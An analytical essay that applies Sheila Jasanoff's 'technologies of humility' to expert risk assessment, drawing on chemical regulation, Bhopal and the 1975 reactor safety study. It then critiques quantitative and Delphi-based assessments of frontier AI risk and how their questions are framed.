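# Technologies of humility and civic epistemology as alternatives to expert AI risk assessment

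## Jasanoff's critique of prediction and the alternative she proposed

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor of science and technology studies, uses the term "technologies of humility" for methods and institutional habits that deal openly with what is unknown, uncertain, ambiguous or uncontrollable about a new technology. She contrasts them with "technologies of hubris", her name for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Her related idea of "civic epistemology" concerns how a society expects its government to produce, test and use the knowledge behind public decisions. She developed these ideas through work on chemicals, mad cow disease and genetically modified crops. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because companies and governments now base decisions about the most capable models partly on expert estimates of harm.

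### How states came to rely on expert risk assessment

In expert risk assessment, specialists estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as a basis for decisions. Its best-known form comes from American chemical regulation. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report that practitioners call the Red Book, divides the work into four steps. Analysts establish whether a substance can cause a disease (hazard identification), work out how the number of cases rises with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people take in, and combine the results into an estimate of the expected harm. The chapter distinguishes risk assessment from risk management, in which officials weigh the estimate against costs, law and politics and choose what to do.

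Regulators had earlier set safety limits without using probabilities. In the early 1950s two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the limit at the highest dose that had no observed effect in animals, divided by 100. One factor of ten allowed for humans being more sensitive than laboratory animals, and the other for some humans being more sensitive than average. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), nobody tried to estimate how likely harm was below that limit.

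The procedure assumes that a safe dose exists. For chemicals that cause cancer, scientists suspected that none did, since even one molecule might add a very small risk. Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in 1958, but no law could simply ban the carcinogenic by-products of manufacturing and energy production. Then testing programs found many carcinogens in products already on sale, while chemists learned to detect them at lower and lower concentrations. Agencies needed a way to decide which exposures mattered. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, completed its first risk assessment document, on vinyl chloride, in December 1975. Five years later the Supreme Court made risk assessment hard to avoid when it struck down a workplace limit for benzene, because the responsible agency had pushed exposure as low as technology allowed without first showing that existing levels posed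 a significant risk.

Numbers were also easier to defend. *Technological Solutions and Contested Interpretations of Scientific Results*, a history of diesel regulation in the United States and West Germany, describes how American officials turned to quantification in the early 1980s, when the evidence linking diesel exhaust to cancer was still ambiguous. Numbers looked objective and seemed immune to criticism in courts and congressional hearings.

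The National Research Council, which codified the method, openly acknowledged how much judgment it takes. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raises tumor incidence by 1 percent, while regulators often worry about risks as low as 1 in 100,000. Below the doses that researchers can test, several mathematical curves fit the same data but give very different risk estimates. Someone has to choose among them, and the Council calls such decisions "science-policy" choices because science alone does not settle them.

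The experts who made such choices drew much of their standing from an older bargain. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, traces it to a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, an engineer and presidential adviser. Bush proposed that the American government keep funding basic research in peacetime while scientists set their own aims and standards. In return, the country would get discoveries, trained people and, eventually, useful technologies. Americans came to call this the "social contract for science". Scientists checked one another's work through peer review, and governments that needed evidence for regulation adapted the practice by setting up expert advisory committees. The bargain began to weaken in the 1980s, partly because of well-publicized cases of alleged fraud. It had also become clear that regulatory science differs from curiosity-driven research. An advisory committee may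 have to decide, for example, who counts as the "maximally exposed person" near a factory, which is as much a social question as a technical one.

### The argument of the 2003 essay

Jasanoff begins her essay, published in the journal *Minerva*, with accidents. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow had forecast a run of "normal accidents" in complex technological systems. Such accidents followed over the next two decades: the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger shuttle and Chernobyl, blood supplies contaminated with the AIDS virus, mad cow disease, and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. American theorists often attributed such failures to avoidable error, especially in large organizations. Jasanoff is more drawn to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who thought risk was built into the way technological societies work, so that each advance brings new uncertainties along with its benefits.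 On that view, better calculation will not solve the problem, and people also have to decide who will bear the risks and how to live with what nobody knows. She therefore rejects the idea of experts "speaking truth to power", in which specialists establish the facts in isolation and politicians then act on them.

Jasanoff uses "technologies of hubris" to mean predictive methods that governments developed to reassure the public and to keep science and industry moving. Her examples are risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modeling. These methods make management and control easier even where uncertainty is high, and they get their authority from claims of objectivity and a disciplined procedure. She accepts that tools of this kind helped make poverty, crime and disease more manageable once social scientists had made those problems visible, but she argues that they have three limits.

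One weakness of predictive methods is their blindness to uncertainty and ambiguity. Analysts work on what they can define, so short-term, well-described dangers get more attention than vague and distant ones. Readers then take a report's technical rigor as a sign that it has covered every risk. Ignorance, meaning not knowing which outcomes are possible, tends to be left out altogether because analysts cannot include an outcome that nobody has thought of in a calculation.

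Predictive methods also pre-empt political debate. People with legitimate objections that do not translate into doses and probabilities struggle to get a hearing. Experts draw the line between objective analysis and politics, usually out of public view. For example, the choice among dose-response curves can determine whether a chemical looks acceptable, yet it reaches the public, if at all, as a technical detail. The Red Book committee had seen this danger and recommended that agencies publish guidelines identifying the steps that involve such choices. Such guidelines help by making the judgments visible, but outsiders still need considerable expertise to dispute them.

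The remaining limit is that the method cannot take in challenges from outside its own assumptions. Specialists can refine a technique for decades without questioning its starting premise, and after a disaster they tend to accept only the lessons that fit that premise. Jasanoff supports this with two examples, both of which can be checked against later evidence.

### Single chemicals and the lessons of Bhopal

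She writes that toxicity testing has become steadily more refined while still assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. That assumption is false. Sprinkle and Payne-Sturges (2021), in *Mixture toxicity, cumulative risk, and environmental justice in United States federal policy*, cite an American survey from 2003 and 2004 that tested pregnant women's blood for 71 toxic substances and found between 35 and 60 in each woman, with a median of 50. Regulators already knew about the problem. The National Academies committee had pointed out in 1983 that asbestos and cigarette smoke together cause far more cancer than the data on each would suggest. It acknowledged that analysts often ignored such effects for lack of data, or used a safety factor to account for them.

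To find out why so little changed, Sprinkle and Payne-Sturges studied archives, statutes and court rulings from 1980 to 2016 and interviewed people who had taken part. Some of their findings fit Jasanoff's diagnosis well. People inside the EPA worried that work on complex mixtures would erode the standard procedures of toxicology, and that no regulation could follow from it anyway. But the law also mattered a great deal, and it would have constrained a more self-critical method too. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 defined "mixture" too narrowly to include chemicals that had changed in the environment, and the benzene ruling tied regulation to proof of significant risk at a particular level of exposure.

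Her example was also slightly out of date when she published it. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 already required the EPA to consider together pesticides that do harm through a common mechanism. Chemicals also multiply one another's effects less often than the asbestos case might suggest. Domingo and Nadal (2026), in *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, report true synergism in about 7 percent of the two-chemical mixtures studied. At realistic doses, most of the evidence points to additive effects. Still, her general point, made in 2003, has held up well. Additive effects are enough to make a limit for a single substance too lenient, and the review finds that most regulators still assess substances singly, although Canada and the European Union have begun to change course.

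The Bhopal example is more complicated. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes why the plant's safeguards failed to contain the reaction. The tank's refrigeration was in use elsewhere in the plant, the scrubber for neutralizing escaping vapor was inactive, the flare tower for burning it was down for maintenance, and the emergency water curtain could not handle a release of that size. More than 40 tons of gas spread through the poor community around the plant. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more. Union Carbide paid $470 million in compensation, based on serious underestimates of how many people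 the gas had reached and how it would affect them over time.

The chemical industry did learn from the Bhopal leak. Its leaders asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) for help, and AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* records that the institute launched the Center for Chemical Process Safety in March 1985, less than four months after the leak. In 1986 Congress gave American communities a right to information about hazardous chemicals near them. A federal workplace standard followed in 1992. It requires 14 elements, including hazard analysis, training and incident investigation.

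According to Jasanoff, nobody produced a new method for assessing the risks of moving a technology between very different cultures of industrial production. Bhopal shows why such a method might be useful. The plant was similar in design to a sister plant in West Virginia, but it ran with reduced staff, high turnover and poorly maintained equipment, and the local government was reluctant to enforce stricter standards for fear of losing a large employer. An analysis of tanks and valves would miss most of that. The National Research Council also observes that process safety management generally assumes the hazard already exists and that someone has accepted it. Because it deals with how to run a dangerous plant well, it offers little help to a city deciding whether to have one.

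Still, her claim is a little too sweeping. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, points to guidelines listing questions that developing countries can ask foreign investors before allowing a new plant. In the late 1980s, large chemical companies also pledged "no double standards" between countries. Applying the home country's rules abroad would have saved lives in Bhopal, but such a pledge does not test whether those rules will work in a different setting. Castleman adds that global companies have since found it easier to avoid responsibility, because separate suppliers and contractors now do so much hazardous work.

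### What humility adds to prediction

Jasanoff describes technologies of humility as methods, "or better yet institutionalized habits of thought", for coming to grips with the edges of human understanding. These are technologies in a social sense, ways of organizing inquiry and discussion. Drawing on studies of disasters, risk analysis and science in policy, she builds them around four questions that she thinks people should ask of almost any enterprise that sets out to alter society:

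- What is the purpose? This is the question of framing, the choice of what the problem is, which decides what evidence and which solutions count.
- Who will be hurt? Vulnerability depends on people's history, location and social ties as well as on their biology, and statistical groupings tend to miss this.
- Who benefits? Distribution covers the gains and losses that a technology brings to different groups, which officials often consider only at the end of a decision, if at all.
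- How can we know? Learning requires people to reflect together on experience, because the same failure can support several explanations.

Jasanoff writes that technologies of humility are needed "to complement the predictive approaches", not to replace them. In *We need technologies of humility*, a later article for the Rathenau Instituut in the Netherlands, she similarly calls the study of risks a valuable but limited strategy, because risk analysts almost always accept a new technology without questioning why anyone needs it. On this view, a dose-response curve remains useful. The four questions concern whether the curve addresses the right problem, whose exposure the analysts had in mind, and what they would do if they discovered they were wrong.

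Jasanoff calls the four points "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force and unforeseeable ripples", and allows that they may not be enough to change institutions. A real weakness of the essay is that it contains no worked case in which an agency used the four questions and reached a better decision, whereas the Red Book, whatever its faults, gave analysts steps to follow. Jasanoff expects wider public engagement to improve the answers, but she does not treat it as a remedy in itself. She warns that participation can come too late to affect the options, or can leave the parties picking apart each other's positions.

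### Civic epistemology and co-production

In *Civic Epistemologies*, Jasanoff defines civic epistemologies as the culturally specific ways publics expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge in its decisions. Americans, for instance, tend to favor open contests between credentialed experts, while many European countries have been more comfortable with negotiation behind closed doors.

The term "civic epistemology" already appears in the 2003 essay, where Jasanoff turns from criticism to her proposal. What people know about a technology's effects is scattered and often private, and she wants societies to bring it together, and "perhaps even" to discipline it, "into a dependable civic epistemology". In that essay, a civic epistemology is something people have yet to build, whereas in her later work every political culture already has one, good or bad. I think the shift is one of emphasis,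 but it has a practical consequence.

The four questions can reveal what experts do not know, but whether admitting ignorance gains or loses trust depends on what a given public expects of its experts.

Both ideas draw on a theory that scholars in her field call co-production. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, Jasanoff (2022) explains it as the close connection between how people see the world and how they wish to live in it, so that knowledge and social order develop together. In her examples, which include the germ theory of disease, the ozone hole and climate change, discoveries did not lead directly to public action. New instruments, trained professionals, groups willing to be seen as affected, and institutions able to certify claims under uncertainty developed alongside one another, often over a long time. She concludes that a government cannot rebuild trust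 merely by insisting that its science is sound, because people's doubts are partly about the politics of how experts made the knowledge.

Some political theorists disagree with Jasanoff. Hélène Landemore, for example, holds that a successful democracy needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on its procedures. Jasanoff replies that such a standard is easy to endorse but hard to find, since people must first agree on the right way to establish facts. Her reply is persuasive for questions such as what level of exposure is acceptable, which involve value judgments at every step, but less so for plainer facts such as the toxicity of methyl isocyanate, which did not depend on the procedure used to establish it.

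### How experts assess frontier AI at the end of 2026

Assessing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually starts with testing the models. Developers and outside evaluators check whether a model can, for example, break into computer systems, carry out long tasks without supervision or help someone make a biological weapon. In the Red Book's vocabulary, this is mostly hazard identification. The tests give evidence of what a model can do under test conditions, but much less evidence of how often people will misuse it or who will be harmed if they do.

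Companies use safety frameworks to connect the results to decisions. These documents tie safeguards to the dangerous abilities measured in the companies' models. Meta published its approach in February 2025, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites it alongside research on decision-making under deep uncertainty and on past AI incidents.

Expert reports and surveys cover some of what tests leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which researchers collect specialists' judgments in repeated rounds, with feedback in between. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 with a recorded region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

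Regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks under the European Commission's supervision. Developers therefore do the first round of testing, much as chemical manufacturers long have. For governments that use these models themselves, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends separate tiers of risk and controls that officials revise as evidence comes in, arguing that sound policy cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030.

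Probabilities are harder to estimate for AI than for chemicals or medicines, where analysts often know what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Frontier AI involves ignorance as well as this uncertainty, because nobody has yet conceived of all the relevant events. Risk assessment also involves value judgments, and *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) finds that proponents of risk-based regulation mostly do not acknowledge them. Jasanoff makes a more basic complaint about the AI debate in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), where she remarks that after decades of studying risk she is struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is".

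## Checking an expert AI risk assessment for three weaknesses

Jasanoff describes general limits of predictive methods, and a reader can check a particular assessment for each of them. An old assessment is a useful first example because its strengths and mistakes have had time to show. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an estimate of how likely American power reactors were to suffer a catastrophic accident. People who work on AI risk still draw on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing that analysts can break a complex failure into observable events and estimate the probability of the whole failure.

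### The reactor study of 1975

The regulator's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting nuclear power. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock writes that officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. In 1972 they began a study, known as WASH-1400, under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team had no accident rate to work from, because no commercial reactor of the type they studied had ever had a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts.

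The team therefore estimated the probability from the probabilities of smaller events. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the pump and valve failures and human mistakes that could have caused it. Engineers often know how frequently a pump fails even when nobody has seen the whole system fail.

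Suppose a cooling system fails only if both its pumps fail, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If either failure would disable the system, the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 1 in 50. The analyst repeats this up the fault tree to get the probability that the whole system fails, then multiplies along a path through the event tree to get the probability of one kind of accident.

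The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country was 1 in 200 per year. Most melts would kill nobody. The chance that one of the 100 reactors would cause 1,000 or more deaths was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. The summary gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for its accident probabilities.

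Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings about the summary, and in 1977 the regulator appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that it had greatly understated its error bounds, but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying "common cause" failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. For example, if one fire can knock out both pumps, 1 in 10,000 is far too low an estimate of the chance that both fail.

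One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The team needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail, and a single rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the answer is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables all three rods, the answer is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) and reported one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

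Lewis agreed with an interviewer in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared his report with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, was more definite about the direction of the error. It put the average at about 12 times too high, but it also put the error bars at too small by a factor of 13.

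The Commission responded in January 1979 with a policy statement, which a staff lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent to a licensing appeal board. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the numerical estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It let staff keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data behind them and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this method, as the reviewers had recommended.

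Two months later an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As Wellock points out, WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred there. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect those findings. The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its headline risk estimate, and an agency that rejected the method because of the estimate would have lost that account too.

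### What to look for and what counts as passing

Jasanoff complains that prediction favors what analysts can define, so a reader should check what the assessment leaves out. The reader should also check whether the stated range covers doubts about the model itself as well as its inputs, and compare the summary with the body, since most people read only the summary. Lewis and colleagues considered it conceptually impossible for fault and event trees to be complete, so an assessment can pass without being complete. It passes if its summary describes the main gaps and the real width of the range, and if it gives only bounds, or acknowledges that nobody knows, where data are thin. WASH-1400 fails because its summary conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but then called it unlikely that the team had missed anything important. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion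 that fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start added almost nothing to the risk.

Her complaint that experts settle political questions out of public view calls for a check on judgments, the choices that evidence alone cannot settle, such as which harms to count or which familiar danger to use as a comparison. To pass, an assessment has to identify who made the important choices and show how the result would change under a reasonable alternative. Outsiders also need a way to object and get an answer. WASH-1400 did well to leave the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society". But even expert readers struggled to follow a calculation through the report, and the team ignored or evaded some of the cogent criticism it received.

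The hardest complaint to check is that predictive methods cannot absorb outside challenges. A reader can look for an objection that came from outside the analysts' field, or that did not fit their method, and find out how they responded. The assessment passes if the objection led them to add a kind of harm, compare different options or concede that the method cannot answer the question, but not if they only adjusted a number. A new assessment may not have faced such an objection yet, so any verdict on it is provisional.

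In the reactor case, the challenge succeeded through the institutions around the study. A congressman's letters led to an independent review, and the regulator changed its position. The summary had compared reactors with plane crashes, hurricanes and meteorites. Lewis and colleagues also recommended similar assessments of other ways to generate electricity, which is the comparison someone choosing an energy source would need.

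### Multiplying probabilities for AI

Researchers have recently begun to adapt these techniques to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion by the probability that every step succeeds and by the harm if it does. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a test of hacking skill. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from all the ranges to show how widely the total could vary.

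A simpler version comes from Wisakanto and colleagues, whose framework appears in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They suggest estimating the likelihood of a harmful scenario like this:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Errors in the estimates compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is modest for events with little or no track record. If all three are too high by that factor, the true answer is 27 times lower, about 1 in 9,000. If all three are too low, it is 27 times higher, about 1 in 12.

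If the three errors were independent, some would usually cancel out, and the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 6.7 (three raised to the power of the square root of three). That gives a range from roughly 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 50. But the same experts often estimate every step. If they share a mistaken view of how capable the models are, that common cause will push all their estimates in the same direction, and the range will widen again towards a factor of 27.

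A simulation can't correct for a chain of events left out of it. Jackson and colleagues explain that this matters more for frontier AI than for reactors or aircraft, because frontier AI has general abilities and operates in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to use state-of-the-art risk modeling, but their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

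This work compares well with WASH-1400 on omissions. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which fits the reviewers' 1978 advice to prefer bounds to single numbers. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse, gradual harms such as disruption of the labor market. Jackson and colleagues likewise put job losses and algorithmic bias outside their scope. These limits are reasonable for a research paper, but it would be dangerous for a company or regulator to later treat the risks that have been modeled as the full list of risks that matter.

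### The panel of 272 experts

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, gets its probabilities by asking experts directly (expert elicitation), not by calculating them from a chain of steps. In September 2025, participants rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw others' answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

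For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. People rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of specialists ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. With business as usual, these five risks came out as the most severe:

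| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. More strikingly, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

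The paper describes 79 percent of its sample as coming from Europe or North America, but that figure excludes 61 people with no recorded region. The share of the whole panel could be anywhere from 61 to 84 percent. Only two members are known to have been in Africa and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. The table lists employers for 227 people, of whom 102 worked at universities, 12 for governments and nine at frontier AI companies. So the companies did not dominate the panel, but few members had inside knowledge of unreleased models.

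The body of the paper is candid about omissions. It warns that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that sudden, security-related harms may be easier to picture on its scale than gradual social ones. It also notes that in earlier forecasting research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the 18 risks are not separate chances of disaster. Nobody estimated the chance that at least one would happen.

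The study partly passes. Its abstract attributes the probabilities to experts' judgment but includes none of these warnings. The confidence intervals could also mislead a hasty reader. They show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, and they would narrow if more such experts joined, even if the whole group were badly wrong. The authors find it somewhat reassuring that forecasting platforms' estimates agree with theirs to within an order of magnitude, which for a probability of 10 percent means anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. Citing dam safety guidelines, they then observe that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as intolerable. This comparison treats an average of beliefs as a measured failure rate, much as the reactor summary treated its probabilities when it compared them with meteor strikes.

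The result of the check on judgments is also mixed. The researchers have released their data and many of the experts' written reasons, and they disclose that an Australian bank paid for the work and reviewed its design. They separate disagreements that evidence could settle, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about who ought to be responsible. They admit that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10 percent threshold.

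But the scale contains large value judgments. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a $100 billion loss or permanent authoritarian rule, though the paper itself suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths. The researchers adapted the scale from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts. Being likely to suffer the consequences was not enough to qualify anyone for the panel, even though its members rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable groups.

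The study does not pass the check on outside challenges, though a later edition could. The list included the welfare of AI systems, but the scale covered only harm to people, their institutions, their property and the environment. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which several said they found difficult. The researchers then left the topic out of their main charts and warned readers not to interpret its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant. They handled the objection honestly but did not change the scale to accommodate it.

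### Who counts as an expert

A panel's answers depend partly on how its members became experts. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how people in AI safety form and pass on shared beliefs, looking at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups share an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good), the long-term future and threats to humanity's survival. On this account, people become experts partly by coming up through the community. A student might meet these ideas in a reading group, choose a career because of them and end up at a company or policy organization that influences how governments think about AI.

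The Delphi study's recruitment shows how that can happen unintentionally. The researchers drew on conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues, though people could also volunteer. One way to qualify was with three substantial research contributions, and an unreviewed paper could count if there was evidence that the community had taken it up. A nurse or a union official who had watched an AI system go wrong at work would have struggled to join the panel.

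The field is also small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* shares four of its eleven authors (Jackson, Raman, Madkour and Murray) with the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's authors also sat on its panel. Murray is also the lead author of the method for quantitative modeling. This overlap isn't improper, but when such documents agree, a reader should not count each as independent evidence.

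Ahmed and colleagues' argument is limited partly because they chose to study one community in depth and did not compare it closely with others. Many fields have forums, prizes and mentors, so it is hard to tell how unusual AI safety is. The way a belief spreads also does not determine whether it is true. The Delphi panel was broader than the community they describe, since 100 of its members claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 106 in privacy. Their finding is a good reason to ask who is missing from a panel, but it cannot show that the panel's estimates are too high.

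### The reply from AI risk researchers

Jasanoff's criticism that prediction neglects vague, long-term dangers fits the regulation of chemicals better than it fits AI safety. Many AI risk researchers could fairly object that much of their field concentrates on those dangers. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition of work on unlikely but extreme harms, with little precedent to go on and deep disagreement even about how events might unfold. Researchers in AI ethics, a neighboring field, more often complain that this work draws attention away from harms that people have already documented.

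These researchers also tend to be open about what their methods cannot do. For example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that its own field's experiments on whether AI makes people more dangerous, including those by leading companies, have too few participants and often lack a control group.

Candor about uncertainty is a good answer to the check for omissions, at least where it also appears in the summary that officials read. It does little for the check on judgments, because an expert can be entirely frank about the uncertainty in a 20 percent estimate and still have decided, with a few colleagues, how many deaths equal the loss of democracy.

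Studying distant and strange outcomes also does not show that a field can accept challenges from outside, because the same circle of people may be imagining all of them. The proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues is a more promising sign. They draw on decades of research into how people use computers to argue that testing a model by itself misses the harm that can result when people use it. They propose comparing what people achieve with the model, what people achieve with ordinary tools such as web search, and what the model achieves alone. If developers adopt such experiments as standard practice, another discipline will have changed what the field measures. But the experiments would still not address the objection that a system serves no good purpose.

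## Deciding which question the assessment should answer

Whether anyone considers an objection about purpose depends on how the assessors stated the problem at the start. Jasanoff calls this step framing and puts it first among her four points. She writes that if people frame a problem too narrowly, too broadly or wrongly, their solution will have the same fault. For example, someone who believes violence is genetic may not look for social causes that a government could change.

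### How the question shapes the answer

Jasanoff gave a more everyday example in Harvard's 2024 podcast *Is AI friend or foe?*, where she discussed AI with two colleagues. One of them, the statistician Susan Murphy, had described algorithms that send patients health suggestions, and said her team didn't want to overburden them. Jasanoff admired this but asked whether, in the case of obesity, we should only nudge patients to eat better or also discuss how Lunchables, a brand of packaged children's lunches, get into the lunchbox.

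If the question is how to nudge patients, the relevant evidence is how they respond to messages, the experts are doctors and statisticians, and the remedy is a better message. If the question is how the food got there, the evidence includes advertising, prices and school rules. Economists and parents know relevant things that doctors do not, and a remedy might be a rule for food companies. A flawless trial of the messages could still leave all of this out.

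In 2003 Jasanoff wrote that few "policy cultures" had adopted systematic methods for revising their first framing of an issue. Her essay suggests some reasons. Institutions tend to notice only what their routines allow. After a failure, people in power and people on the margins may see different causes, and when the facts are uncertain, their disagreement can last a long time. In American chemical regulation there is also a legal reason, since an agency cannot easily revise a frame that Congress wrote into a statute.

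### Four questions about the same model

Suppose a company has developed a model that is better than any before it at programming and AI research. People could reasonably ask at least four questions about it:

| Question | Evidence needed | Possible remedies | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to release? | Tests of misuse and of safeguards against outside users | Filters, restricted access, a later launch | Harm before release, or without one |
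| Should the company train it, or use it internally? | Staff and model permissions, monitoring, security | A waiting period, tighter permissions, no training run | Harm from customers' use, and benefits the public loses |
| What is it for? | The problem to solve and other ways to solve it | A narrower system, a different tool, or nothing | Accidents and misuse that a good purpose does not prevent |
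| Who should control it? | Ownership, legal duties, powers to inspect and stop it | Public oversight, shared control | Whether anyone is technically able to control it |

Even "Is it safe to release?" has more than one meaning. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed unintended harms in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. A hiring system that unfairly rejects women is unlikely to cause mass casualties, and a chatbot that treats everyone equally might still help someone make a weapon.

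It is hard to say what a general-purpose model is for, because customers will use it in ways its developer never planned. The developer's own use is easier to ask about. OpenAI, for example, has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People can debate whether that goal is good, and who would gain and lose from it, without first predicting every use of the model.

Asking who should control the model reveals facts that a safety test would not. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticizes the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. He writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A safety test would give the same results under that arrangement as under a strict regulator. But a perfectly accountable owner could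 still lose control of a model, so the question cannot replace technical testing.

### What an assessment triggered by release misses

The choice between assessing release and assessing internal use became urgent in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at both companies. Mills reported that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

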